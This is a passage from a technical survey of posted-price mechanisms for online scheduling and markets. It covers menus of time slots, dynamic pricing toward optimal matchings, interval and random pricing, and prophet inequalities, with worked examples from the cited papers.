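The proof that the algorithm is monotone covers only a fixed estimate, and monotonicity can fail when the estimate changes. Suppose the estimate is 1 and machines with speeds 1, 2 and 4 have loads of 4, 3.5 and 4. If the next job has size 2, it goes to the machine with speed 2. A job of size 2.2 would take too long there, and the fastest machine is full, so this job triggers a new estimate of 2.5. The new estimate allows it on the slowest machine, so it goes there even though it is larger than the job of size 2. As in Flex-Fit, the designer can restore monotonicity by sending the triggering job to the fastest machine and raising the estimate afterwards, since every larger job would also trigger a change. If the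 new estimate is half the fastest machine's greatest possible load after this job, the same analysis gives a ratio of 15 instead of 12.5.

### Menus of time slots

A schedule with a good maximum can still have a poor average. Suppose a job of length 10,000 joins an empty queue and 100 jobs of length 1 arrive immediately after it. If the jobs run in order of arrival, their completion times add up to 1,015,050, compared with 15,150 if the short jobs go first.

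In *Prompt Scheduling for Selfish Agents*, Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018) minimise the weighted sum of completion times, where a job's weight is its owner's cost for each unit of waiting time. The designer offers a menu instead of a price for each machine. Each entry gives a machine, a time interval and a price, and the owner picks one when she arrives. The schedule is prompt, meaning that she learns at once when her job will run. According to Eden and colleagues, earlier online algorithms for this problem either left jobs waiting without a start time or could interrupt them.

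The table gives their bounds, again up to constants. P is the length of the longest job, W is the largest weight, n is the number of jobs, and B is an upper limit on the weights, which is known to the designer in advance.

| Jobs | Menu | Ratio | Lower bound for any prompt algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| any length, equal weights | intervals without prices | log P | log P |
| equal length, any weight | priced slots | log W · (log log W + log n) | log W |
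| any length, any weight | priced intervals | (log n + log P) · log B | the larger of log P and log B |

The benchmark is the best schedule possible when all jobs are known in advance and can be interrupted. The lower bounds also hold for randomized algorithms and for algorithms that use faster machines than the optimal schedule does.

If all weights are equal, the designer doesn't need prices and can delay long jobs by not offering them early intervals. The designer must still decide how much time to reserve for each length. Repeating intervals of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on leaves too little room if many short jobs arrive. Starting with a long run of short intervals needlessly delays medium-length jobs if few short jobs arrive. Both layouts have ratios of at least order √P.

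Eden and colleagues use a nested pattern instead. Each block consists of two copies of the previous block followed by one interval that is twice as long as the longest so far:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4.

Intervals of each length take up the same total time, here 4 units for each of the three lengths. A job of length 4 that arrives at an empty machine gets the last interval, from 8 to 12, so it finishes three times as late as it would if it ran at once. In general, a job of length 2ᵏ that arrives at an empty machine finishes at most k + 1 times as late, which is where the logarithm comes from. If earlier jobs have taken the first suitable intervals, many of them are at most as long as the new one, so an optimal schedule would also have to include a lot of work before it.

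If the designer continued this pattern forever, the ratio could again be of order √P, because more and more time would go to intervals longer than any job that has arrived. The menu therefore adapts when the current block has no suitable interval left for an arriving job. If the job is no longer than the block's longest interval, it starts a new block; otherwise, it extends the current one.

The lower bound comes from having to commit on arrival. At time zero, the adversary sends one job of length P, then two of length P/2, then four of length P/4, and so on, so each batch contains the same amount of work. To test whether a single-machine algorithm can have a ratio of c, the adversary sends up to 16c + 1 batches. Finishing half of every batch by time 8cP would take more than 8cP units of work, so in some batch the expected number of jobs that finish after that time is at least half. The adversary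 stops after that batch. If it contains N jobs, the algorithm's expected cost is at least 4cPN, whereas running the shortest jobs first costs at most 4PN. Job lengths can halve only about log P times, so the argument works for c up to order log P. The same lower bound applies to a central algorithm that must also give start times immediately, so selfish choice adds at most a constant factor here.

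When weights differ and all jobs have length 1, prices must keep early slots open for urgent jobs. Eden and colleagues give each slot a minimum weight, using a similar nested pattern. Suppose the next three slots are reserved for jobs with weights of at least 2, 4 and 8, respectively, and the fourth is open to everyone. The designer makes the fourth slot free and charges 3 · 2 = 6 for each of the first three. Taking the first slot instead of the fourth saves three units of waiting. An owner whose job has weight 1 values that saving at 3, so she takes the free slot, while an owner whose job has weight 4 values it at 12 and pays for the first slot.

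When jobs differ in both length and weight, the designer makes about log B copies of every interval and sets prices that reserve each copy for jobs above a certain weight. The designer therefore needs to know B. Both upper bounds for weighted jobs contain a factor that grows with log n. The lower bounds lack this factor, so better menus may exist.

### Machines with owners of their own

Saving fast machines for large jobs can leave them with less work than slower ones. If machines belong to different owners who are paid to process jobs, the owner of a fast machine might then gain by understating its speed. Li and colleagues therefore looked for prices that never leave a faster machine with a lower load than a slower one.

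The designer charges for the slow machines instead of the fast ones. Suppose machines with speeds 1 and 2 have loads of 1 and 2, respectively, and the designer charges ½ for the slow machine and nothing for the fast one. An owner with a job of size p compares 1 + p + ½ on the slow machine with 2 + p/2 on the fast one, so she chooses the slow machine only if p is at most 1. The slow machine's load then rises to at most 2, which doesn't exceed the fast machine's load.

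Even a central algorithm that maintains this fairness has a ratio of at least order √m. Li and colleagues show this with machines of slightly different speeds and one job for each machine, sized to take exactly 1 unit of time on it. If the jobs arrive in increasing order of size, a faster machine must always have strictly more jobs than any slower machine in use. With 100 machines, the fastest therefore ends up with at least 14 jobs. If the requirement applies only to machines whose speeds differ by a factor of at least 2, prices achieve a ratio of order log m. When all jobs have similar sizes, the ratio is constant.

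These prices give job owners no reason to lie about sizes. Li and colleagues proved that machine owners also have no reason to lie about speeds if there are only two machines or all jobs have the same size. For any number of machines and any job sizes, both sides will be truthful if every job goes to the machine with the highest reported speed and its owner is paid at a rate based on the second-highest speed, but the ratio is then m. *Online Selfish Load Balancing* (2024) asks whether a truthful online mechanism for related machines with selfish owners can have a ratio below m.

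Other work on pricing jobs aims to maximize revenue. In *Online Revenue Maximization for Server Pricing* (2019), the seller posts a menu to jobs drawn from a probability distribution. *Stateful Posted Pricing with Vanishing Regret via Dynamic Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2020) does not assume a distribution and compares the seller's revenue with that of the best policy in a given collection.

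## Markets with known valuations: static prices, dynamic prices and ties

In most of the problems so far, the designer knew nothing about the agents still to come. Suppose instead that a seller knows which buyers will come and how much each values every item, but not the order in which they will arrive. The seller wants to maximise welfare, the sum of the buyers' values, so the best possible price of anarchy is 1. A central algorithm would achieve this, because it could compute an optimal allocation in advance and give each buyer her share when she arrives. Any loss under posted prices therefore comes from letting the buyers choose.

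If the seller knew which buyer was coming next, prices would do just as well, because the seller could set infinite prices on everything except the items meant for that buyer, as Cohen-Addad, Eden and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Invisible Hand of Dynamic Market Pricing*. The hard part is finding prices that work whichever buyer comes next.

### Market-clearing prices and the ties they leave

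Economists have a standard notion of good prices for such a market. Prices are Walrasian, or market-clearing, if the seller can give every buyer a set of items that is best for her at those prices, with no item going to two buyers and a price of zero on every unsold item. Any such allocation maximises welfare, a result that Duguet, Harks and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Regret Walrasian Equilibria for Combinatorial Markets*, recall as the first welfare theorem. To see why, compare the allocation with any other one. No buyer would have a higher value minus price under the other allocation, so adding up over all buyers gives

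welfare − prices of items sold ≥ other welfare − prices of items sold there.

The Walrasian allocation sells every item with a positive price, so the amount subtracted on the left is at least as large as the amount subtracted on the right. The welfare on the left is therefore at least as high.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable allocation exists, and an indifferent buyer may choose something else. In an example from Cohen-Addad and colleagues, Alice values item a at 100 and item b at 1, while Bob values either item at 1. Each wants only one item, and the optimal welfare is 101. All three pairs of prices in the table are Walrasian.

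| Prices of a and b | What can happen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 99 and 0 | Alice comes first and takes b; Bob cannot afford a | 1 |
| 100 and 1 | Alice and Bob both leave without buying | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | Bob comes first and takes a; Alice takes b | 2 |

Prices of 50 for a and 0.5 for b are also Walrasian and create no ties. Alice gains 50 from a and only 0.5 from b, and Bob gains only from b, so welfare is 101 whoever arrives first. But in some markets, all Walrasian prices create ties. If Alice and Bob both value a single item at 1, the only Walrasian price is 1, and at that price both may decline to buy. A price of 0.5 does not clear the market, since both want the item, but it guarantees a sale.

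Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2015), in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?*, showed that the lowest Walrasian prices always leave ties, and found conditions under which demand for each good at those prices exceeds supply by at most one buyer. One extra buyer would hardly matter if a good had a hundred copies, but the last row of the table has only one copy of good a, so one extra buyer is enough to ruin the outcome. Teng and Wang (2026) note in *Learning Anonymous Pricing for Online Resource Allocation* that static prices also depend on tie-breaking when buyers are drawn from probability distributions.

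### Three buyers and three items

In the next example, also from Cohen-Addad and colleagues, no static prices are good enough, with or without ties. There are three items, and each buyer wants one item from a different pair.

| Buyer | Values at 1 | Values at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | a, b | c |
| Bob | b, c | a |
| Carl | c, a | b |

The optimum is 3, since every buyer can have an item they want. Under any static prices, however, welfare can be 2 or less. If an item costs 1 or more, the buyers who want it gain nothing by buying it, so it may stay unsold, and welfare is then at most 2. If all prices are below 1, suppose a is the most expensive item. Alice and Carl both want a, but each also wants another item that costs no more, so Alice may take b and Carl may take c. Bob wants only b and c, so if he comes last, he gets nothing and welfare is 2.

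With prices below 1, the first two buyers always find an item they want, so the best static prices have a ratio of exactly 2/3. Random static prices can raise the ratio to 8/9. If the seller assigns three different prices below 1 to the items in random order, then for any order of arrival the last buyer gets nothing with probability 1/3, and expected welfare is 8/3. No random static prices can do better, because some item is the most expensive with probability at least 1/3, and the adversary can have the two buyers who want that item arrive first.

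Changing the prices once, after the first sale, removes the loss. Suppose Alice comes first and takes a. Carl now wants only c, while Bob would take either b or c. The seller makes b cheaper than c, so Bob takes b whether he comes before or after Carl. The example is symmetric, so a similar change works after any first sale, and welfare is always 3.

The best general guarantee for static prices is only partly known. Cohen-Addad and colleagues guarantee at least half the optimal welfare for any valuations by selling items in packages. The seller takes an optimal allocation and sells each buyer's share as a package, priced at half that buyer's value for it. Welfare equals the buyers' payments plus their gains (value minus price). If someone buys the package meant for Alice before she arrives, they pay half her value for it. If it is still available when she arrives, she could gain half her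 value by buying it, so she gains at least that much from whatever she chooses. Each package therefore adds at least half its intended buyer's value to welfare.

When each buyer wants one item, the packages are single items, so ordinary static prices guarantee at least 1/2, and the example shows that they cannot guarantee more than 2/3. For markets where every value is 0 or 1, Eden, Feige and Feldman raised the guarantee from 1/2 to just above 0.51. *How Many Prices Suffice?* (2026) reports that fully dynamic prices can also do better than prices that depend only on the remaining stock when buyers are random.

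### Computing the dynamic prices

Cohen-Addad and colleagues proved that repricing always reaches the optimum in matching markets, where each buyer wants at most one item. The price of anarchy is therefore 1, whatever the order of arrival and however buyers break ties. Before each arrival, if the numbers of remaining buyers and items differ, the seller adds imaginary buyers or items of no value to make them equal, then computes prices as follows.

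1. Match buyers to items so that the total value is as high as possible.
2. Draw an arrow from every item x to every other item y. If the matching gives x to buyer i, the arrow's length is vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y), the amount by which she values x above y.
3. Delete every arrow that lies on a cycle of total length zero.
4. Shorten each remaining arrow by a small amount ε, chosen so that all remaining cycles still have positive length.
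5. Add a starting point with an arrow of length zero to every item. The price of an item is minus the length of the shortest path to it from there.

The graph is similar to the one used earlier to reproduce an online algorithm, but here each arrow's length depends on a single buyer's valuation, which the seller knows. The length of a cycle is the welfare lost if each buyer on it exchanges her item for the next one. This loss cannot be negative, because the matching is optimal. If it is zero, the exchange produces another optimal matching.

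Since prices come from shortest paths, every arrow from x to y that the seller kept satisfies

P(x) − P(y) ≤ vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y) − ε.

Buyer i therefore strictly prefers x to y. Cohen-Addad and colleagues also show that the price of x is strictly below her value for it, unless that value is zero, so she buys an item. If she picks another item y, the seller must have deleted the arrow from x to y. That arrow was on a cycle of length zero, so exchanging items around the cycle gives an optimal matching in which she gets y. The remaining buyers and items can still complete this optimal matching, and the seller repeats the calculation for them.

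In the three-buyer example, suppose the first matching gives a to Alice, b to Bob and c to Carl. The arrows from a to b, b to c and c to a each have length 0 and form a cycle, so the seller deletes them. The other three arrows have length 1, so no path has negative length and every item is free. Suppose Alice then takes a. The arrow from b to c has length 0 because Bob values both items, and the arrow from c to b has length 1 because Carl values c but not b. These arrows form a cycle of length 1, so the seller keeps both. With ε = 1/3, the length of the arrow from b to c falls to −1/3, so c costs 1/3 and b is free. Bob now strictly prefers b, and Carl gains 2/3 by taking c.

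Bérczi, Bérczi-Kovács and Szögi (2021), in *A dual approach for dynamic pricing in multi-demand markets*, give a shorter proof. They assign a price to each item and a surplus to each buyer, so that an item's price plus a buyer's surplus is always at least her value for the item. By a theorem of Egerváry, the lowest possible total of prices and surpluses equals the highest possible welfare. Among the assignments with the lowest total, they choose one where price plus surplus equals value only for pairs that occur in some optimal matching, and where a buyer's surplus is zero only if some optimal matching leaves her out. No buyer can gain more than her surplus, and she can gain that much only from items she gets in some optimal matching. If her surplus is zero, she may also leave without buying, which is consistent with an optimal matching too.

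### Where dynamic prices fail

The argument fails for some buyers who want several items. Cohen-Addad and colleagues give a counterexample with a coverage valuation. In such a valuation, each item covers certain weighted elements, and a set of items is worth the total weight of the elements it covers, counting each element once. For example, a buyer of advertising slots might value the number of different people she reaches.

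Their market has four items, a, b, c and d. Buyer 1 has a coverage valuation in which a and d are worth 3 each and b and c are worth 2 each. Items b and c do not overlap, so together they are worth 4. The other buyers each want one item. Buyer 2 values a or b at 2, buyer 3 values a or c at 2, and buyer 4 values d at 1. The only optimal allocation gives a to buyer 1, b to buyer 2, c to buyer 3 and d to buyer 4, for a total of 8.

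Any of the four may come first, and a wrong first choice can no longer lead to the only optimum. The initial prices must therefore make every buyer strictly prefer her own item:

- Buyer 4 buys d only if P(d) < 1.
- Buyer 1 values a and d equally, so P(a) < P(d), which puts P(a) below 1.
- Buyers 2 and 3 must prefer b and c to a, so P(b) < P(a) and P(c) < P(a).
- Buyer 1 must prefer a to b and c together, so 3 − P(a) > 4 − P(b) − P(c), or P(b) + P(c) > 1 + P(a).

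By the third condition, P(b) + P(c) is less than 2P(a). The last condition then requires P(a) to exceed 1, which contradicts the second. No prices can guarantee the optimum, and the next best allocation is worth 7.5, so the ratio is at most 7.5/8, or about 94 percent. Walrasian prices do exist in this market. If every item costs 1, the optimal allocation gives each buyer one of her best options, but buyer 1 is indifferent among a, d, and the pair b and c.

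Buyer 1's valuation lacks a property called gross substitutes. A valuation has this property if raising the prices of some items never makes the buyer drop an item whose price has not changed. Suppose a and d are almost free, b costs a little more than 1/4 and c is free. Buyer 1 takes b and c. If the price of c rises to 2, she switches to a and d, dropping b although its price has not changed.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues show that static prices are enough to reach the optimum when all buyers have gross-substitutes valuations and there is only one optimal allocation. In this case, there are no cycles of length zero. The Alice and Bob market with prices of 50 and 0.5 is an example.

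Selling packages at static prices can also help when buyers' valuations are far from gross substitutes. Suppose every buyer values two separate sets of items at least as much together as apart, as with left and right shoes. The seller starts with the packages of an optimal allocation and prices each at its full value to the intended buyer. Whenever some buyer would be just as happy to buy several packages, the seller merges them and prices the merged package at her full value. After a tiny cut in every price, each buyer gains from at most one package. If she takes one meant for somebody else, she values it just as highly as that buyer does, so no welfare is lost.

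### Buyers who want several items

Multi-demand valuations are more general than those in matching markets but are still a special case of gross substitutes. A multi-demand buyer wants up to a fixed number of items, k, and values a set at the sum of her values for the best items in it, up to k of them. Berger, Eden and Feldman (2020) use a five-item example in *On the Power and Limits of Dynamic Pricing in Combinatorial Markets* to explain why the method for matching markets fails for these buyers.

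| Buyer | Wants | Values at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | two items | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | two items | c, d, e |
| 3 | one item | a, b, e |

The optimum is 5, for example with a and b going to buyer 1, c and d to buyer 2, and e to buyer 3. Other optimal allocations give buyer 1 either c or d. If she takes a and c, buyer 2 can have d and e, and buyer 3 can have b. But if she takes both c and d, only e is left for buyer 2, and the total falls to 4. Deleting every arrow on a zero-length cycle allows her to take both, because it checks her deviations one item at a time.

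Prices of 0.1 for a and b and 0.2 for the other three items solve the problem for the first arrival. If buyer 1 arrives first, she takes a and b. If buyer 2 or 3 arrives first, a total of 5 is still possible whatever that buyer chooses. After the first sale, the seller must change the prices. For example, if buyer 1 has taken a and b, e must cost more than c and d so that buyer 2 leaves it for buyer 3.

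Berger and colleagues found such prices for up to three multi-demand buyers and any number of items. They first proved that parts of different optimal allocations can be combined. In the simplest case, where the buyers together want exactly as many items as there are, an allocation is optimal if every buyer gets as many items as she wants and each of them is an item she gets in some optimal allocation. The seller can therefore ignore the values and group the items by which buyers can get them. In the example, the groups are {a, b}, {c, d} and {e}. On a cycle of three groups, the seller deletes only the arrows into and out of the smallest group, here {e}. Buyers may then deviate only in ways that the others can compensate for. Three buyers allow few possible cycles, so Berger and colleagues could check them all.

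Later papers extended this result to more cases. Bérczi and colleagues covered any number of buyers who want two items each, provided every optimal allocation gives each of them two. Pashkovich and Xie (2022), in *A Two-Step Approach to Optimal Dynamic Pricing in Multi-Demand Combinatorial Markets*, solved the problem for four multi-demand buyers, for any number of buyers who want up to three items each, and for markets with at most two optimal allocations. They left the general multi-demand case open. They also credited Ezra and colleagues with proving that dynamic prices are optimal for identical items if each additional copy is worth no more to a buyer than the one before.

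For gross substitutes in general, even the case of two buyers is difficult. Bérczi, Kakimura and Kobayashi (2020), in *Market Pricing for Matroid Rank Valuations*, studied buyers who value a set by the number of useful items in it. A buyer of network links, for example, might find a link useful only if it does not close a loop. Dütting and Végh had conjectured that for any two such buyers, there are prices that lead to an optimum whoever comes first. Bérczi, Kakimura and Kobayashi proved this for some types of valuation, including the case where one buyer wants one item from each of several pairs, whatever the other's valuation. They left the full conjecture open.

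*Worst-Case Welfare of Item Pricing in the Tollbooth Problem* (Tan, Teng and Zhao, 2021) describes dynamic pricing as solved for all gross-substitutes buyers. It cites Berger and colleagues for this, but they list it as an open problem. In January 2023, *Envy-free dynamic pricing schemes* still listed only special cases as settled.

A positive answer could not extend much beyond gross-substitutes valuations. Berger and colleagues proved that any valuation without that property can be combined with buyers who want one item each to form a market where no dynamic prices guarantee the optimum. Gul and Stacchetti had stated the same limit for Walrasian prices in 1999, but Yang later found an error in their proof, and Berger and colleagues gave the first complete one. Even so, the coverage example has Walrasian prices but no optimal dynamic prices, and Berger and colleagues give a market where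 the reverse is true.

### Intervals on a line

Tan and colleagues measured how much static prices lose when the buyers, not the seller, break ties. In their problem, each buyer wants one particular path in a network and has no use for only part of it. The simplest network is a single line, where every buyer wants an interval. The items could be consecutive hours in a hall, each with its own price.

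On a line, static prices reach the optimum if the seller can decide what indifferent buyers do, but the best guarantee is exactly 2/3 of the optimum if the buyers decide for themselves. Tan and colleagues prove that no higher guarantee is possible, using an example with three hours and four buyers.

| Buyer | Hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 1 |
| 2 | third | 1 |
| 3 | first and second | 2 |
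| 4 | second and third | 2 |

The optimum is 3, either from buyers 1 and 4 or from buyers 2 and 3. At a price of 1 per hour, all four buyers are indifferent, and a seller who could break ties would simply pick one of these pairs. Without that power, no static prices guarantee more than 2:

- If the first and third hours each cost at most 1, buyers 1 and 2 may come first and take them. Nobody wants the second hour alone.
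- If the first hour costs more than 1 and the other two together cost at most 2, buyer 4 may come first and take those two. Buyer 1 cannot afford the remaining hour. The same argument works with the first and third hours exchanged.
- Otherwise, the three hours together cost more than 3. The buyers' payments cannot exceed their total value, which is at most 3, so at least one hour stays unsold. Each buyer's value equals the number of hours she takes, so welfare is at most 2.

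Dynamic prices do better in this market and always achieve the optimal welfare of 3. The seller can start by charging 0.9 for each hour. Every buyer then strictly wants to buy, and any first sale is part of an optimum. If buyer 1 comes first, the seller then charges 0.2 for the second hour and 1.5 for the third. Buyer 4 will pay the total of 1.7 for both hours, but buyer 2 will not pay 1.5 for the third. The other cases are similar.

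To prove that static prices can guarantee 2/3 on every line, Tan and colleagues start from prices at which all buyers in an optimal allocation are indifferent. The seller then chooses some indifferent buyers whose intervals do not overlap and changes the prices slightly so that only these buyers strictly want to buy. This can fail if other indifferent buyers would together take exactly the same hours. For instance, the three hours must cost less than 3 in total to serve buyers 1 and 4, but more than 3 to keep buyers 2 and 3 out.

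Tan and colleagues therefore construct three groups of buyers that avoid this problem and together cover each hour exactly twice. In the example, the groups are buyer 3 alone, buyer 4 alone, and buyers 1 and 2 together. The three groups' values sum to twice the optimum, so the best group is worth at least 2/3 of it. The seller serves that group and sets infinite prices on all other hours.

On networks shaped like a tree, static prices guarantee 2/3 of the optimal welfare if the seller breaks ties, and at least about 1/7 if the buyers do. On general networks, static prices cannot guarantee any constant fraction. Tan and colleagues construct networks with m links where static prices lose a factor of at least order m^(1/8), even if the seller breaks ties. The loss still grows as a power of m when the seller has a fixed number of extra copies of every link.

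## Selling to buyers whose values are unknown or random

In the markets with Alice, Bob and Carl, the seller knew what every buyer would pay but not the order in which they would arrive. Sellers usually know much less. A theatre may not know who will want which seats. It may know the range of prices that people have been willing to pay, or have enough sales records to estimate how likely each value is. The goal is still to maximise welfare.

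### Random prices in place of information

Suppose a shop has one copy each of many items. Each buyer wants one item from her own list, values any item on it at 1, and values all others at 0. The seller doesn't know the lists. If everything is free, the number of buyers who get an item they want is at least half the maximum possible, but no larger fraction is guaranteed.

Letting each buyer pick at random barely helps. Suppose 100 flexible buyers arrive first, each wanting either an item that nobody else wants or any one of 100 popular items. Then 100 more buyers arrive, each wanting one particular popular item. An optimal allocation serves all 200. If the flexible buyers choose at random, nearly all of them take popular items, and only about 103 buyers get an item.

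RANKING puts the items in a random order at the start, then gives each buyer the first remaining item that is on her list. Karp, Vazirani and Vazirani devised the algorithm, and Cohen and colleagues reproduced it with tiny static prices. In this example it serves about 137 people. The popular items near the front of the order go first, so later flexible buyers increasingly take the items that only they want. Its inventors proved that RANKING always serves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the optimal number on average, and that this is the best possible guarantee.

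Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *An Economic-Based Analysis of RANKING for Online Bipartite Matching*, replace the tiny prices with larger ones, which lead to the same purchases and make the guarantee easier to prove. For each item, the seller draws a number w uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets the price at

p = e^(w−1).

Prices therefore lie between 0.37 and 1, and each buyer takes the cheapest remaining item on her list.

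Each sale adds 1 to welfare, of which p goes to the seller as revenue and 1 − p to the buyer as surplus. Eden and colleagues show that for any buyer i and any item j on her list,

E[surplus of i + revenue from j] ≥ 1 − 1/e.

An optimal allocation consists of such pairs, so adding the inequality over all pairs in it shows that expected welfare is at least (1 − 1/e) times the number of pairs.

To prove the inequality, take item j out of the shop, fix the prices of all other items, and let p be the price that buyer i then pays. If she gets nothing, let p be 1. Now put j back at its random price. Every buyer has the same items to choose from as before, plus possibly one more, so buyer i still gains at least 1 − p. If j costs less than p, it certainly sells, because either someone takes it before buyer i arrives or she prefers it herself. Writing p as e^(y−1), this happens whenever w is below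 y, so the expected revenue from j is at least

∫₀^y e^(w−1) dw = e^(y−1) − 1/e = p − 1/e.

Adding the buyer's surplus of at least 1 − p gives 1 − 1/e, whatever p is.

Prices drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would lead to the same purchases, but the inequality would fail for some pairs. In the hardest known example for RANKING, the last buyer almost never gets anything, and the item she wants brings in only about 1/2 on average at uniform prices, less than 1 − 1/e.

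### Values within a known range

When buyers value the same item differently, the seller must decide whether to sell now or wait for someone who values it more. If values can be arbitrarily high, no scheme can guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum. Researchers therefore often assume that every value lies between two known limits, L and U. They usually measure a scheme by dividing the optimum by the welfare it achieves, so a ratio of 1 is perfect and larger ratios are worse.

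Suppose the seller has a large stock of identical units and each buyer wants one. Let φ(z) be the price when a fraction z of the stock has gone, and suppose it never falls. If sales stop at z, everyone who left without buying valued a unit at less than φ(z). In the worst case, each buyer paid exactly what her unit was worth to her, and the seller turned away enough people with values just below φ(z) to use up the whole stock. Counting the whole stock as 1, the optimum is then φ(z), and the welfare achieved is the area under the price curve up to z. To keep the ratio at α, the seller needs

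φ(z) ≤ α · ∫₀^z φ(u) du.

If the two sides are equal, the slope of the curve is always α times its height, so the price grows exponentially. The seller offers the first 1/α of the stock at L, which is enough if only buyers with value L come. After that the price is

φ(z) = L · e^(αz−1).

It should reach U just as the stock runs out, so that the seller never has to turn away a buyer with a value above the last price. This gives U = L · e^(α−1), or

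α = 1 + ln(U/L).

If values range from $1 to $10, the ratio is about 3.30. The seller offers the first 30 percent of the stock at $1. The price then rises to $1.92 when half the stock is sold, $5.17 when 80 percent is sold, and $10 at the end.

No online algorithm can do better, even with randomisation. An adversary can send enough buyers with value L to take the whole stock, then as many with a slightly higher value, and so on up to U, and can stop at any time. An algorithm with ratio α must therefore sell at least 1/α of the stock at L. To maintain that ratio as the value rises from v to v + dv, it must sell a further dv/(αv) of the stock. By the time the value reaches U, these sales add up to (1 + ln(U/L))/α of the stock. This cannot exceed 1, so α must be at least 1 + ln(U/L).

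A seller with few units cannot follow a smooth curve. Sun, Nekouyan Jazi and colleagues (2024), in *Static Pricing for Online Selection Problem and its Variants*, found the best deterministic prices for every stock size. For values between 1 and 10, their formula gives these ratios:

| Units in stock | Best deterministic ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.40 |
| 10 | 3.69 |
| 100 | 3.34 |
| very many | 3.30 |

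A seller with two units prices the first at 1 and the second at 2.70. If a buyer with value 1 takes the first unit and two people with values just below 2.70 follow, welfare is 1 when almost 5.40 was possible. If buyers with values 1 and 2.70 take both units and two people with value 10 follow, welfare is 3.70 when 20 was possible. In both cases, the best possible welfare is about 5.40 times the welfare achieved.

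A single random price removes this disadvantage. Sun and colleagues draw x uniformly between 0 and 1 before the first buyer arrives and charge φ(x) for every unit, using the same curve as for a large stock. If a buyer with value v pays whenever she can afford the price, her expected payment is the area under the curve up to the point where it reaches v, which is v/α. At any price, the number of units sold equals the number of buyers in the optimal allocation who can afford that price. Expected revenue is therefore at least 1/α of the optimal welfare, and expected welfare is at least as high as expected revenue. The ratio is 1 + ln(U/L) for any stock size, so for a single unit it falls from 10 to 3.30.

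Sun and colleagues prefer a single price for everyone because it is fairer and gives buyers no reason to keep checking whether a flight has become cheaper. But the guarantee holds only on average over the random draw of the price. With values between 1 and 10, the price exceeds 5 about one time in five, and the seller then sells nothing if no buyer values a unit at more than 5.

Random static prices are also as good as any online algorithm when the seller has several different items. For values between 1 and 10, the ratio rises slightly, to about 3.48. As U approaches L, the ratio tends to e/(e − 1), the reciprocal of RANKING's guarantee of 1 − 1/e.

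Static prices do worse if each additional unit costs more to produce than the last, as when a cloud provider's power costs rise faster than the load on its servers. With a low static price, the seller keeps selling to people with low values even when the next unit is expensive to make. The best ratio that Sun and colleagues obtain with a static price here is 1 + ln(h(U)/h(L)), where h(v) is the highest profit the seller could make by selling every unit at v.

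*Posted Price Mechanisms for Online Allocation with Diseconomies of Scale* instead draws a separate random price for each unit, from a distribution that depends on how many units the seller has already produced. The paper calculates a lower bound α* on the ratio of any online algorithm with k units. The random prices match this bound for two units, and their ratio is at most α* · e^(α*/k) in general. If α* is 3, this upper limit is 3.09 for 100 units but 5.47 for five, so the guarantee is much weaker when there are few units. In numerical comparisons, these prices consistently did better than deterministic prices or a single random one.

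### Half the expected maximum

When the seller knows the distribution of each buyer's value and the values are independent, the benchmark is the expected optimum, which is what someone who could foresee all the values would achieve on average. Guarantees relative to this benchmark are called prophet inequalities. They hold for every set of distributions but not for every sequence of values, so they are weaker than the worst-case guarantees in the rest of the theory.

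For a single item, the seller can secure half the expected optimum with one static price, equal to half the expected highest value:

p = ½ · E[max vᵢ].

Let q be the probability that the item sells. Expected revenue is then qp. When buyer i arrives, the item is still there with probability at least 1 − q. This depends only on earlier buyers, so it is independent of her own value. If the item is there, she gains vᵢ − p or zero, whichever is larger. The buyers' total expected surplus is therefore at least

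(1 − q) · E[max vᵢ − p] = (1 − q)p,

because the sum of these gains is at least the gain of the buyer with the highest value. Revenue and surplus together are at least qp + (1 − q)p = p, which is half the expected optimum. If the price is too low to keep the item for someone who values it highly, the seller at least collects p. If it is too high to sell the item often, most buyers had the chance to buy it.

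According to *Generalized Prophet Inequalities for Online Auctions* (2026), the study of prophet inequalities began with work by Krengel and Sucheston in the 1970s, and Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that one threshold is enough.

An example with two buyers shows that no online algorithm can guarantee more than half the expected welfare achievable by someone who knows every value in advance. The first buyer values the item at 1. The second values it at 100 with probability 1 percent and at nothing otherwise. Selling to the first buyer gives welfare of 1. Waiting for the second also gives 1 on average, and so does any random choice between the two. Someone who knew the second buyer's value in advance would get 100 with probability 1 percent and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.99. As the second buyer's high value becomes rarer and proportionally larger, the ratio approaches 1/2. Posted prices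 therefore do as well in the worst case as a central algorithm that sees each buyer's value on arrival, before deciding whether to sell.

The seller can do better if all buyers' values come from the same distribution. *Asymptotically Optimal Welfare of Posted Pricing for Multiple Items with MHR Distributions* (Braun, Buttkus and Kesselheim, 2021) gives the best guarantees for one item as 1 − 1/e with a static price and about 0.745 with dynamic prices. The static result depends on how the seller handles ties. Suppose almost all of many buyers value the item at exactly 1, but there is a small chance that one values it so highly that the expected optimum rises from about 1 to about 2. Any fixed price attracts either all the ordinary buyers or none, so expected welfare is about half the optimum. If the ordinary values vary even slightly, the seller can pick a price that, on average, only one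 ordinary buyer is willing to pay, which raises expected welfare to about 1 − 1/e of the optimum.

For many common distributions, including uniform, normal and exponential ones, the fraction of the optimum that dynamic prices lose approaches zero as the number of buyers grows. Braun and colleagues prove that this fraction is of order 1/log n with n buyers, even if there are many items and each buyer's values for them are independent. Unlike in the two-buyer example, very high values are too rare under these distributions to account for much of the expected optimum.

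### Prices for many items

Feldman, Gravin and Lucier (2014), in *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices*, extended the single-item argument to buyers who want several different items. They assume that each buyer's valuation is fractionally subadditive (XOS), which means that the buyer has one or more lists that give every item a value, and a set is worth its highest total on any one list.

For example, a traveller might have a camping list that gives a tent 4 and a sleeping bag 2, and a hotel list that gives a voucher 5. All three items together are worth 6 to her. If the optimal allocation gives her the tent and the sleeping bag, their value of 6 splits into the camping list's shares of 4 and 2. If the sleeping bag has already been sold, the tent is still worth at least its share of 4. XOS valuations include all gross-substitutes valuations and the coverage valuations described earlier.

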